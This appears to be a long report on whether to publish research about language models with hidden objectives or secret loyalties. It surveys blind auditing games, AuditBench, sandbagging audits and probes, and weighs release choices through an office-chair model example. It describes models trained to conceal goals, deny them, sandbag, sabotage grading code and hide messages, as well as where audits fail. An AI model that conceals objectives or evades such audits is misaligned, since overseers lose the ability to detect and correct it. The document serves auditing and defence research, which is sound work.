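The university group would tell attackers little new by reporting that its method works, since Graf and colleagues have already planted a brand preference and Lamerton and Roger a narrow loyalty. An intelligence service would gain almost nothing. A supplier with one competent engineer would gain more, mostly from the code and training examples, which would save it the work of making the preference appear reliably while the model denies having one. How much work that is depends on whether an AI agent can rebuild the model from the group's written account alone. If one can, withholding the code would protect very little, and the group would have to think harder about the account itself. If agents fail repeatedly, most of the help to an attacker is in the code and examples, at least until better agents arrive.

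## Estimating what a publication adds for auditors

A paper about a hidden objective may describe a technique for finding such objectives. It may also supply a model whose objective is known, which lets auditors measure how often their techniques work. The more often they work, the more reassuring it is when an audit of a real model finds nothing.

Suppose that, before an audit, a model has a hidden objective with probability *π*, and that the audit detects such objectives with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability that the model has one is *π*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *πd*). If *π* is 1 in 100, an invented figure, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1 in 125 when *d* is 20 per cent, 1 in 250 when *d* is 60 per cent, and 1 in 2,000 when *d* is 95 per cent. Auditors who have never tested themselves on a known objective can't tell which of these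 results applies to them. A publication helps them if it raises *d*, or even if it only lets them measure *d*.

### The first blind auditing game

Anthropic built its chocolate model to make this kind of measurement. The model's hidden objective was to please reward models. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* (2025), the researchers taught the model about 52 fictional errors in reward models, including a preference for a particular style of naming variables in code. Evan Hubinger called the work "a multi-month, somewhat difficult project".

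The researchers first had to check that the model had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits. Anthropic had not trained the model to exploit five of the 52 errors, but it exploited those as well. It also exploited errors that it first read about during a conversation.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Two could use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Researchers label each feature by looking at the text that activates it.

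| Team | Weights and a sample of the training data | Sparse autoencoders | Found the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | No, could only query the model | No | No |

The winning teams examined internal features, tried to make the model drop its usual role, and searched the training data. *How do secret loyalties differ*, an essay on LessWrong, points out that the teams identified the objective after finding the data that had implanted it. The third team's success shows that auditors could identify the objective without sparse autoencoders.

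The game is good evidence that access to the weights and training data matters, but it can't show which matters more, because every team that had the weights also had the data. Only one team had neither, so its failure could be partly due to skill or luck. Searching the data works only if the auditors' sample includes the material that implanted the objective.

The researchers later compared eight techniques, this time knowing what the hidden objective was. They searched the data, used sparse autoencoders, wrote the start of the model's answer, and had the model speak as someone other than the assistant. Samuel Marks, one of the paper's lead authors, told VentureBeat that the model had learned to hide its objective as the assistant but sometimes revealed it when playing the user. Having the model play the user revealed something about the errors in 1.2 per cent of samples, while having it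 describe the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4 per cent.

Each sample takes little compute, so an auditor can draw many even though these rates seem low. If the samples are independent, 20 of them give a 21 per cent chance of at least one revealing answer with the first technique and 91 per cent with the second. The auditor would still have to recognise that answer among the others, which is easier for someone who knows the objective.

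Human auditors can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic researchers replaced them with AI agents that could question the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts and tended to fix on an early guess. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and searching the data by meaning. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so the agents might do worse on an unfamiliar model.

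### What later test models added

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (December 2025), Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues rebuilt the chocolate model using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B and released it with its training data. When the original appeared, Marks told VentureBeat that making such a model would be difficult without "arbitrary access to the internal structure of the training process". Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access to their own copy. But the replication is weak evidence of how easily strangers could have done the work, because Marks took part and the team had the original training documents.

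The replication showed auditors the risk of relying on results from one model. Having the model speak in another role worked on the original but almost never on the copy. An automated interrogator also got hardly any confessions, even when it was given the hidden objective.

A sparse autoencoder did better, with one feature that became active when the model exploited several different errors, such as adding needless decimal places and recommending films. The autoencoder had been trained on the ordinary Llama model, so auditors may not need to train a new one for every suspect model. But the feature also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the team ran no blind game, so nobody knows whether an auditor would have noticed it.

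In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a much larger set. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, from flattering users to favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They used two methods to install each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess it, which made 56 models. They released these along with smaller versions based on Qwen 3. An AI auditor running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

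At the end of each audit, the auditor made ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| What the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model speaking as the user, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The start of the model's answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
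| Any of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri, Anthropic's automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by nearly four percentage points on models with stronger training against confession. One of the easiest models to audit was sceptical of laws on AI. The auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chat, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoders, and 15 of 16 with each of two of the black-box techniques.

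In the 2025 game, only the teams with white-box access won, which seems to contradict this result. But those teams could also search the training data, and none of the AuditBench tools did that. The two results suggest that the data gave the earlier teams much of their advantage. A direct test would give some auditors only the weights and others only the data.

The AuditBench auditor also made poor use of its tools. It never tried raw text completion in two-thirds of the attempts that offered it without a helper. Changes meant to make the models honest led them to confess to faults they did not have, and the auditor pursued these false leads. In another case, the evidence clearly showed a model growing increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for sycophancy. A more capable auditor might avoid such mistakes, which could change how the tools rank.

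The training method mattered as much as the choice of tool. Across all tools, the average success rate was 51.3 per cent for the easiest of the four groups of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered the success rate. If a team had tested itself only on the easiest group and then audited models resembling the hardest, it would have overestimated *d* by a factor of more than two.

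Even the lower figure is not quite *d*. The auditor always made ten guesses and knew that every model had a planted behaviour, so it never had to decide whether one was present. Its success rate therefore doesn't measure false alarms.

### False alarms and probes

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, did include innocent models. The red team built two models that sandbagged, meaning they hid an ability during a test, and three harmless decoys with odd habits. The blue team had to tell them apart and spent up to 160 person-hours on the first phase. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three decoys to be sandbagging, so it classified only one of the five models correctly. In a second phase of up to 80 person-hours, the blue team could also train the models and got two right. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers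 on average. One team and five models are too few to establish a reliable detection rate.

The outcome was quite different in January 2026, when Anthropic tested a light version of its pre-release audit on three models that sabotaged work inside the company and two ordinary models. A human auditor and an AI agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the ordinary ones. Anthropic had not trained the sabotaging models to hide what they did, so this result shows only that the audit works in basic cases.

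The sandbagging game also tested linear probes, which are among the simplest ways to read a model's internal activity. To make a probe, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of text, for example honest and deceptive answers. At a chosen point in the model, each text produces a long list of numbers, or vector. One common kind of probe is the difference between the two averages:

*w* = (average vector for deceptive text) − (average vector for honest text)

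For a new text with vector *h*, the probe calculates the dot product *w* · *h* and flags the text if the result exceeds a threshold. This takes so little computing that a company could run it on every answer. But the researcher needs examples of what the probe should detect, so must know roughly what to look for.

Taylor and colleagues found probes much more useful than black-box methods. Probes correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbagging models across many tasks. But they also raised false alarms about harmless behaviors, such as using too many double negatives, and the blue team had trouble deciding when to trust their results. Earlier research had more success, using probes to detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave.

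*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such tools can detect that a model has recognised a test. This matters to auditors because a model that knows it is being audited may behave better than usual. When the UK AI Security Institute asked models after a conversation whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5 per cent of tests, compared with 12.5 per cent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of cases, compared with 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5.

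Donnelly and colleagues trained a Qwen model to add a special symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning the test in its written reasoning. They could then use the symbol to identify which conversations the model had recognised as tests. They tried ten linear probes and two other methods of reading the model's internal activity, all built from the unaltered model, and none reliably detected the recognition. They consider this an easy case because the model relied on obvious cues.

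Recognising a test differs from having an objective, and a probe for a secret loyalty would face its own problems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggests looking for signs that one person or organisation has a special influence on the model's actions compared with others. But ordinary knowledge about a famous person might look similar, and a narrow loyalty may produce only a weak signal.

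### Whether built flaws resemble real ones

Every detection rate so far comes from models that researchers built to audit. A flaw that arises in ordinary training might be much easier or much harder to find, and nobody has a collection of models with known flaws of that kind for comparison. More test models built by researchers would make an estimate of *d* more precise but no more relevant to real models. Such an estimate could be worse than none, because people who see a precise figure may trust a model they would otherwise have treated with caution.

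Flaws that researchers deliberately build into a model may be easier to find, because training on one narrow subject tends to leave traces. Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that comparing a model's internal activity before and after such training can reveal what the training was about. Sheshadri and colleagues accept that their AuditBench models may be easier to audit for this reason. A flaw that emerged gradually in a long and varied training run might leave no such trace.

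Hidden objectives that researchers build in may also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues trained sandbagging into their models directly, so auditors could not catch the models planning it in their written reasoning. A model that chose to sandbag without being trained to might reveal its plan there, but it might also notice the auditors' efforts and adapt to them. The objection is serious because tests on built-in objectives could overstate or understate how well auditors would find the other kind, by an unknown amount.

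In *How to Train Your Model Organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied one source of this error, the damage that training does to a model's other abilities. They retrained 80 small models from an earlier collection using a different method. The originals had kept 85.7 per cent of the base model's score for conversation but only 46.7 per cent of its score for natural reasoning, and retraining recovered much of the loss. One original had learned to answer only yes or no. It gave no explanation when auditors asked for one, which made it harder to audit for a reason unrelated to hiding anything.

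Damage also affected a white-box tool, the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate calculations into words. In a second collection of 19 models, it revealed planted habits more clearly in those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. These models had only one or two billion parameters, and a correlation across 19 models is quite uncertain. But Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in new models they had trained to show demographic bias in medical reasoning.

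They also list what earlier projects measured, and credit the researchers behind the chocolate model and AuditBench only with checking that the planted behaviour appeared. This is a little unfair to the AuditBench researchers, who also checked whether their models still followed instructions. Even so, a reviewer should ask how much any new model organism differs from the original model apart from the planted flaw. If the training has obviously damaged it, auditors can learn little from its detection rate about models that people would actually use.

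Researchers who build model organisms can answer part of the objection. They can vary the training, as AuditBench does, and trust a tool only if it works across several training methods. They can also learn more from a tool's failures than from its successes. If a tool fails on a model that should be easy, as the probes did for Donnelly and colleagues, auditors have good reason not to rely on it in harder cases, whereas a success shows only that it works on one kind of model. These answers weaken the objection when test models are used to compare tools, but a tool's success rate on those models is still not an estimate of its success rate on accidental flaws.

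The case is much stronger for deliberate tampering. Taylor and colleagues describe their method as representative of a malicious developer who wants to fool evaluators. If an attacker also trains a model on one narrow subject, auditors could use traces of that training as evidence. An accidental flaw leaves no record of anyone installing it, but tampering can leave traces outside the model, in logs, stored data and records of code changes, as *How do secret loyalties differ* points out.

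How well test models represent real tampering depends on when the attacker acts. Most test models get their flaw in the last round of training, as an open-weight model altered for distribution would. An insider may interfere much earlier, and later training might make the traces harder to detect. Auditors would learn more about insider tampering from test models that go through a long period of ordinary training after the flaw is added, though these would cost more to make.

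### Does defence have the advantage?

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, Banerjee gives five reasons why secret loyalties are easier to defend against than accidental misalignment. He does not say that defence is easy, and he isn't confident that the leading companies are taking the necessary measures.

The reason most relevant to publication is that a method of installing a loyalty might also help defenders detect it. They could use the method on their own models, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in other models. Banerjee calls this a weak claim, meaning only that such a link is possible. AuditBench gives it some support, since certain tools worked well on models trained in one way, but those tools often failed on models trained in another. Defenders would therefore need to know the attacker's method or try many.

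Banerjee adds that attackers need a way to check that the loyalty works, and defenders might find the same check. But attackers know what they installed, and when Lamerton and Roger gave auditors less than full information, the auditors rarely found anything. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a further difficulty. Standard backdoor detectors try to reconstruct a fixed trigger, which a broad loyalty may not have.

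Another claimed advantage is that attackers would leave evidence in their instructions. Banerjee expects them to use a company's AI research agents, because he thinks the work will probably be too hard for one person. The attackers would have to explain the task in fairly plain language, and the company could monitor those messages. Monitoring might catch an engineer, but it would be less reliable against an executive who can bypass it, and it offers no protection against someone who alters an open-weight model at home.

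Banerjee also expects a loyalty in one company's model to be absent from others, so models from different companies could check each other's work. This should work well for code, where a reviewer can test whether a suspicious passage is dangerous, but less well for advice, because honest advisers often disagree. Models built on the same open weights could also share a loyalty. Banerjee thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead of its rivals, which would leave its best model without a comparable one to check it.

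He argues that catching an attacker once makes further attempts much harder, since the person can be dismissed, prosecuted or shut out of the industry. Fixing an accidental flaw gives no such protection, because the next training run may produce it again. But deterrence depends on finding out who was responsible. With Grok and Qwen, outsiders could not even establish whether anyone had intended the behaviour. The person a model is loyal to may not be responsible either, since an admirer could install a loyalty to a politician who knew nothing about it.

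Finally, Banerjee thinks auditors could test every likely principal by name. He counts about 25 high-priority candidates, mainly senior officials and company leaders, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes all technical insiders. Knowing the principal's name alone helped Lamerton and Roger's auditors only a little, so a real search would also have to cover the conditions that trigger the loyalty. If auditors tested 50 conditions for each principal, with 20 conversations per condition, 25 principals would require 25,000 conversations and 2,000 would require two million. Neither list includes ordinary companies, and nobody could list every business that might want its products recommended.

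However, *How do secret loyalties differ* points out that the attacker is an intelligent adversary who can study the auditors' techniques. Forethought suggests that companies might keep some details of their audits private if attackers would benefit greatly from practising against them. Nobody appears to have measured how much they would benefit. On balance, Banerjee's comparison is plausible for an insider at a well-monitored company, because several of his defences apply there, but much less convincing for someone who distributes an altered open-weight model.

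### Who can use the gains

Auditors can use a technique only if they have the access it requires. Developers of closed models usually let outsiders only query the models. The team that failed in 2025 had the same limited access.

| Auditor | Usual access | What published research can add |
|---|---|---|
| Team inside the developer | Weights, training data and records | Every technique described here, including searching the data |
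| User of an open-weight model | Weights, but rarely the training data | Probes, sparse autoencoders and full control over what the model reads |
| Outside tester of a closed model | Queries only | Better questions and some of the black-box techniques |

The last group may be unable to use even black-box techniques. The three most successful tools in AuditBench needed more control over the model's input than a normal chat window provides. An auditor limited to chat would have had the 35.5 per cent success rate instead of 58.0 per cent. Companies differ in how much control they give programmers, so an outside tester should check what the service permits before relying on a published rate.

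Open test models let outsiders practise techniques that they can't yet use on closed models. This prepares them for better access, but until they get it, most of the benefit goes to the developers. Marks told VentureBeat that he would like companies to give new models to people with a record of finding hidden goals, because if they found none, that would provide some assurance. The assurance would be much weaker if the company only let them ask the model questions. Published auditing games can at least help outsiders argue for more access, since an auditor who is offered only a chat window can cite evidence that this restriction may lead them to miss a hidden goal.

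When authors claim that their model organism will help auditors, they should say which auditors they mean and what access those auditors have. A paper whose only successful technique requires the training data may be very useful to a few large developers and nearly useless to everyone else. Helping those developers can still justify the work, because they serve so many people. But the authors should not count regulators or customers among the beneficiaries unless those groups could realistically get the data.

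The university group's office-chair model would probably add only a little to what auditors can already do. One of the AuditBench behaviours is subtle self-promotion, which the AI auditor reliably found through ordinary chat because it showed in everyday answers. A preference for one supplier should show in much the same way once somebody asks about purchases. The group could offer more by including decoys, such as a model that often recommends a supplier because its chairs really are cheaper, so that auditors could measure false alarms as well as detections. Shops and small auditing firms that download open-weight models would benefit most, since they have the weights but not the training data, and no list of likely principals would include an office-furniture supplier. They would learn how many purchasing questions to ask before a clean result is good evidence that a model has no hidden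 preference for a supplier.

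## Choosing what to release: findings, models, data or methods

The university group can announce that it has built the office-chair model without letting anyone use it, or let people use it without explaining how to build it. The group needs to decide separately whether to release each item it holds, because the items help different people and it could take back very few of them.

| Item | What auditors gain | What attackers gain | Can the group undo the release? |
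|---|---|---|---|
| The finding that the objective worked and stayed hidden | A reason to look for such objectives | Confidence that the goal is within reach | No |
| Detection results | Knowledge of which tools to use and how far to trust a clean result | Knowledge of which checks a model must pass | No |
| Query access | Practice with black-box techniques | Answers to study or imitate | Yes, except for answers that people have already collected |
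| Weights | Practice with every technique except searching the training data | A finished model and some clues to its training | No |
| Training data | Practice in screening and searching data | Examples to adapt to another principal | No |
| Training code | A way to check the work and build variants | A way to build variants for their own purposes | No |
| Written method | Grounds for judging how realistic the model is | Knowledge of which approach works | No |

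By contrast, the group can nearly always release a withheld item later. That favours caution about the last four rows, but it doesn't justify withholding everything, since auditors lose months of practice while they wait.

Releasing one item can also reveal another. Code that generates training examples is almost as useful as the examples themselves, so a group gains little by publishing the code and withholding the examples. A model's outputs can also reveal part of its training. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everyone else normally. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their AI auditor a tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor used this clue to identify the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14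 of 16 on another. Anyone else who downloads such a model can use the same tool to learn what its training data contained.

Letting people query a model reveals less than releasing its weights. Someone could still collect thousands of answers and train another model to imitate them, so the host should cap the number of queries and watch for bulk collection.

Written accounts vary most in how much they help an attacker. An author can name the general approach or list every setting. The author can also explain how to train a model not to reveal its objective, which may be the part an attacker most lacks. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their models revealed the hidden behaviour on about 9 or 51 per cent of test prompts, depending on how the team had installed it. The stronger of the team's two forms of training against such disclosure cut these rates to about 1 and 2 per cent. A reviewer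 should therefore assess the passage on concealment separately from the passage on the objective.

### Delay, vetted access and harmless stand-ins

The best reason to delay publication is to let auditors investigate the model before they learn its hidden objective. A delay would not allow time for a fix, as it does with a software flaw, because nobody can patch a hidden objective the same way. Anyone who reads a paper that names the objective can no longer take part in a blind test, so a group could offer auditors the model first and publish the objective a few months later. By then it would also have a detection rate to report and a better idea of how much the model helps auditors.

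A group that delays releasing a method should announce in advance what will end the delay, such as a date or a completed test. Otherwise, a temporary delay can easily become permanent without anyone deciding it should. Delaying release also keeps a method from being misused for less time as AI agents get better at reconstructing methods from short descriptions.

Vetted access lets a group share an item with some people and refuse others. Lamerton and Roger used a light form of it, offering further details of their training data on request and inviting researchers who wanted to try white-box techniques on the models to get in touch. Their online summary lists no conditions for recipients. Under a stricter scheme, the group would check who is asking and why, require secure storage, and forbid recipients to pass the files on. Even then, it could not take back copies it had already shared.

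Lamerton and Roger also removed sensitive details from their paper, which uses a letter in place of the name of the politician the models favour. But their online summary names the politician. Authors protect a detail only if they remove it from every public version.

Vetting can also put small auditors at a disadvantage. A reviewer will find it easy to approve a well-known laboratory and hard to judge a two-person auditing firm, which may need the test model more. Hosting can reduce this problem. The group would keep the weights on its own computers and either let auditors run white-box tools there or have them submit their tools and receive a score. The group could then admit more people, because none of them would leave with a copy. However, it would have to pay for computers and staff time, and a university group may have to stop hosting when its grant ends.

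A third way to limit the danger is to train a model to do something harmless instead of the behaviour that worries people. Many of the AuditBench behaviours are of this kind. All the models play a fictional assistant from a fictional company. One grows more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on, and another becomes defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. An attacker has no use for finished models like these two. But some of the behaviours are less mild. One model introduces flaws when it writes code for scoring other models in training, and another slips hidden messages into text that it predicts will become training data. A group that publishes a collection should therefore assess each model separately.

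Using a stand-in for a harmful behaviour doesn't make the method safer, because the same training may work with the harmful behaviour. Stand-ins can also mislead auditors about how hard the harmful behaviour would be to find. Lamerton and Roger's openly violent training data made screening look too easy, and a mild stand-in could make it look too hard.

Donnelly and colleagues also found that their model did not reliably add the harmless symbol it was meant to produce whenever it recognised a test. The symbol appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to a standard multiple-choice exam, but in only 0.2 per cent of the scenarios designed to see whether an AI agent would misbehave. Those scenarios matter most for safety, and the original model had remarked on being evaluated in 13.5 per cent of them. A tool that predicted the symbol well could therefore still be poor at detecting when a model recognises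 a test.

### What earlier groups released

Researchers have made very different choices about broadly similar work:

| Work | What outsiders could get | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| *Sleeper Agents* (2024) | The paper, but not the models, which were versions of Claude | Not stated |
| Anthropic's auditing game (March 2025) | The paper, but not the model, also a version of Claude | Not stated |
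| Souly and colleagues (2025) | The paper, but no code or data | A warning helps defenders more than attackers |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, replication of the auditing game (December 2025) | The model and its training data, including documents from the original project | Auditing research would benefit from more public model organisms |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, AuditBench (2026) | The models, their training data, the code that produces them, the AI auditor and the tests | To develop auditing as a quantitative science |
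| Lamerton and Roger (2026) | The paper with its auditing prompts; more about the training data on request | Not stated for the restriction; they want others to try white-box techniques |

The first two rows are weak evidence of how Anthropic judged the risk of misuse, because the company sells access to Claude and so had a commercial reason to keep the weights private whatever the models had learned to do. The open releases all used models whose weights were already public.

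Among the reasons in the table, only Souly and colleagues weigh the benefit to attackers against the benefit to defenders. Neither the announcement of the replication nor the main text of the AuditBench paper discusses misuse. This omission is defensible for the models, because few people could do harm with a chatbot that flatters its users or adds chocolate to recipes. It matters more for the code and data, which someone could adapt to produce more harmful behaviour. The researchers may have judged that other papers had already described these methods well enough, but a reader can't tell whether they considered misuse.

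Anthropic benefited from the original chocolate model without releasing it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, techniques that the teams developed during the game later informed audits of the company's production models. Outsiders had to wait nine months for the replication, which was not quite the same model. In one test, the researchers showed each model some news articles, one of which mentioned a newly discovered preference of reward models. They checked whether the model catered to that preference more than when the article attributed it to somebody else, such as a mathematician. This difference grew by 11 percentage points over the original model's training, but in the replication it was small and could have been due to chance. Auditors who practise on the public copy may therefore be looking for a less general objective than the one in the private model.

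The replication team also compared two ways of installing the objective and reported which one gave the model the more general aim. People who build test models need this result, but an attacker who wanted to give a model a broad loyalty would need it too. Auditors could use the released model without it, so the team could have published the model and shared the comparison only with researchers who asked.

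Releasing methods has helped other safety researchers. Donnelly and colleagues used a two-phase training process similar to the one in AuditBench to build a test model for a problem that AuditBench does not cover. A policy of withholding methods would have made that model harder to build. Their work is also evidence that outsiders can adapt a released method to a new purpose.

### Releasing the model but not the method

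In an online comment, one author of *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* suggested a middle course of building and studying the models without describing how to make them. The comment does not mention releasing the models, but the agenda recommends doing so. Combining the two gives a policy of publishing the model and keeping the method secret.

The policy meets many auditors' needs, since they can test a tool on a model without the code that produced it. It also withholds working details from the people who could use them best, such as a small firm with one competent engineer.

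The strongest evidence against it comes from AuditBench, where success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The most successful tool gave the model raw text to continue. It found the behaviour in 86.6 and 82.6 per cent of audits of the two groups of models whose behaviour was installed by one method. It helped much less on the other two groups, and its advantage over ordinary chat largely disappeared on models given the stronger training not to confess.

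If a group released only models of the first type and didn't describe their training, auditors could develop the false confidence that Sheshadri and colleagues warn about. If it released a mix of types without labels, auditors would get an average result that might not describe any one type.

Auditors should practise without knowing how a model was trained, because they won't know this about a real suspect model. Afterwards, when deciding how much a clean result means, they need to know whether the tool has worked against one kind of training or several.

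The group could meet most of this need by sorting its models into anonymous families. It would tell auditors that families A and B came from different installation methods, without describing either method. Auditors could then see how much their success rate varied between families and report the lowest figure as well as the average. They still could not judge whether either method resembled one an attacker would use. To address that, the group could show the full methods in confidence to an independent reviewer, who would publish an opinion on how realistic they are.

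Secrecy about methods also makes it harder to catch mistakes. The agenda asks for "reproducible" model organisms, but other researchers cannot reproduce a model without knowing how it was made. If the *Sleeper Agents* team had published only its conclusions, other teams might not have discovered that durable backdoors may be harder to make than they seemed. A confidential replication by one outside team would make some mistakes easier to catch.

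Withholding the method would not keep it entirely secret either. Clues can come from the model's own answers, as with the model that invented Anthropic employees, or from comparing a model before and after training, as Minder and colleagues did. Neither technique recovers the full method, so an attacker would still have some work to do. But the group should say that withholding the method only delays attackers.

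Releasing a model while withholding the details of the method works best when the hidden objective is a harmless stand-in for a dangerous one. Such a model is of little use to anyone except auditors, but other people could use the method to do damage. A model that encourages political violence, like Lamerton and Roger's, is itself dangerous because someone who doesn't know how to train models could use it. Researchers should keep control of the weights of a model like this, even if they publish an outline of the method.

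### A break-even calculation

A reviewer can use a simple calculation to compare what an item gives attackers with what it gives auditors. All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that an attacker succeeds in installing a hidden objective with probability *p*, and that auditors then catch it before it does harm with probability *d*. The chance of harm is *p*(1 − *d*). Suppose that publication raises the first probability by Δ*p* and the second by Δ*d*. Expected harm falls if

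(*p* + Δ*p*)(1 − *d* − Δ*d*) < *p*(1 − *d*).

Multiplying out the brackets and cancelling *p*(1 − *d*) from both sides leaves Δ*p*(1 − *d* − Δ*d*) < *p*Δ*d*, or

Δ*p*/*p* < Δ*d*/(1 − *d* − Δ*d*).

The left side is the proportional increase in the attacker's chance of success. If auditors catch 20 per cent of hidden objectives and publication raises this to 30 per cent, the limit is 0.1/0.7, or about 14 per cent. For an attacker whose chance was 10 per cent, publication would then do net harm only if it raised that chance above about 11.4 per cent. If publication raises detection by only two percentage points, the limit is 0.02/0.78, or about 2.6 per cent, and the same attacker's chance could rise only to about 10.3 per cent before publication did net harm.

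Because the limit is proportional, the same paper can pass for one attacker and fail badly for another. The table applies the formula to the invented attackers from the earlier example of marginal uplift, again starting from a detection rate of 20 per cent.

| Attacker | Chance of success without and with the paper | Proportional increase | Detection rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence services | 90% and 92% | 2.2% | 21.7% |
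| Small firms with one machine-learning engineer | 10% and 30% | 200% | 73.3% |
| People with no technical training | 0% and 0.1% | No limit | 100% |

A small improvement in auditing would outweigh the help the paper gives an intelligence service. To outweigh the help to the small firms, auditors would have to become more than three times as successful. In the last row, nobody would have succeeded without the paper, so any undetected success counts against publishing it. That row might still matter least, because it adds few attacks in total. A reviewer who expects several kinds of attacker should compare the total expected harm from all of them before and after publication, rather than require every row to pass.

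The better auditors already are, the larger the proportional increase that a given gain in detection can justify, because the gain removes a larger proportion of what they miss. If the average success rates for the hardest and easiest groups in AuditBench, 22.2 and 51.3 per cent, were true detection rates, a gain of ten percentage points would justify an increase of about 15 per cent for the hardest group and 26 per cent for the easiest. But authors rarely know *d* to within ten points, so a result close to the limit should not settle the decision.

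The formula also leaves out several things that a reviewer can partly put back:

- Auditors may not check every model. If they check only half, the limit of 14 per cent falls to about 6 per cent.
- More people may try after reading the paper. If the number of attackers grows by a tenth, the limit falls from 14 to about 4 per cent. A rise of a tenth in the harm from a typical success has the same effect.
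- Attackers may adapt. If they study the published detection results and the auditors' gain shrinks from ten points to two, the limit falls to 2.6 per cent.
- Auditors may also use what they learn to find flaws that nobody installed. The formula counts none of that benefit, so it can be too strict.

Weighing misuse risks against benefits for auditing is most useful when a group does it separately for each item it might release. If the group assesses a paper as a whole, the value of the detection results may easily justify publication, and the group may then include the training code without asking what the code adds to the risks or benefits.

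### The office-chair model, item by item

The university group should publish its finding, which would tell a dishonest supplier almost nothing new. Shops would learn that a model they download may favour a supplier and deny doing so.

It should also publish its detection results in full, including the purchasing questions, how many times it asked them, and the rate of false alarms on harmless decoys. An attacker could use the questions to practise evading detection, so the group should explain how to write new ones and advise shops not to rely on the published set. The detection results are the most valuable thing the group has, because shops benefit from them even if they never use the model.

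Before releasing either of these, the group should run a blind test, inviting auditors to query several unlabelled models, including the altered one, the original and the decoys, and say which have a hidden objective. Three months should be enough because the task is small. Small auditing firms that want to try white-box tools will need more than query access, so a few of them should get the weights during the test under an agreement not to share them.

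The hardest decision is whether to release the weights. One argument for release is that the supplier the model is trained to recommend doesn't exist, so nobody profits from the recommendations, and a developer who accidentally built a shopping assistant on the model would find out once a customer tried to place an order. A public release would also reach the shops and small auditing firms that would gain most from the model. The main danger is that someone could redirect the preference to a real supplier with a little further training, which would save them most of the work of building such a model.

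The group can measure that danger by giving one engineer or AI agent the altered weights and another the original model, then comparing how long each takes to produce a preference for a second fictional supplier. If the altered weights save little time, the group should release them publicly after the blind test, with a plain warning and a link to the original model for comparison. If they save a lot, it should keep the altered model on its own computers and let auditors work on it there.

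The training examples should go only to vetted researchers, because a dishonest supplier could replace the fictional name in them with its own and start training the same day. Shops don't need the examples, and the only auditors who do are those who test methods of screening data. Most of these auditors work for developers or universities that the group can easily identify.

The group should publish the code that sends questions to a model and scores the answers, because auditors can apply it to any model. It should withhold the training code from everyone except one outside team that agrees to repeat the experiment and publish whether it worked. Training code might raise the detection rate by two points at most, so under the break-even calculation it would be worth releasing only if it raised a supplier's chance of success by less than about 2.6 per cent. A tested program almost certainly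 helps an engineer more than that.

In the written method, the group should name the original model, say that it used fine-tuning, and report how much the training damaged the model's other abilities. It should leave out the settings, the make-up of the examples and how it taught the model to deny its preference. Before publishing, it should run the two-agent uplift test on the draft. If the agent with the draft succeeds much more often than the agent with only the earlier papers, the draft still contains too much. If both agents usually succeed, the group may as well publish the full method, since secrecy would then hinder researchers more than attackers.

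These choices are subject to the original model's licence and to any review the university or conference requires. The group should set a date, perhaps a year after publication, to reconsider withholding the training examples, the training code and the full method. By then, better agents may have made the secrecy pointless, or auditors may have found a reliable way to detect this kind of preference.

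Some changes to the project would call for different decisions. If the group had used a real supplier's name, it should not release the weights publicly, because the finished model would already serve that supplier's interests. If the model looked for ways to help its principal in every conversation, attackers would learn something new even from the bare finding, so the group should seek advice before announcing it.

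## Rules and review for publishing hazardous AI research

Several bodies besides the university group could demand changes to the office-chair model, at different times and with different powers, so the group doesn't have the final say over it.

| Who | When they can act | Strongest step they can take |
|---|---|---|
| The authors' institution or laboratory | From the first proposal onwards | Forbid the work or its release |
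| A funder or training programme | When it awards money or places, and later through its conditions | Withdraw support |
| A conference | After authors submit, and sometimes after publication | Reject the paper or revoke its status |
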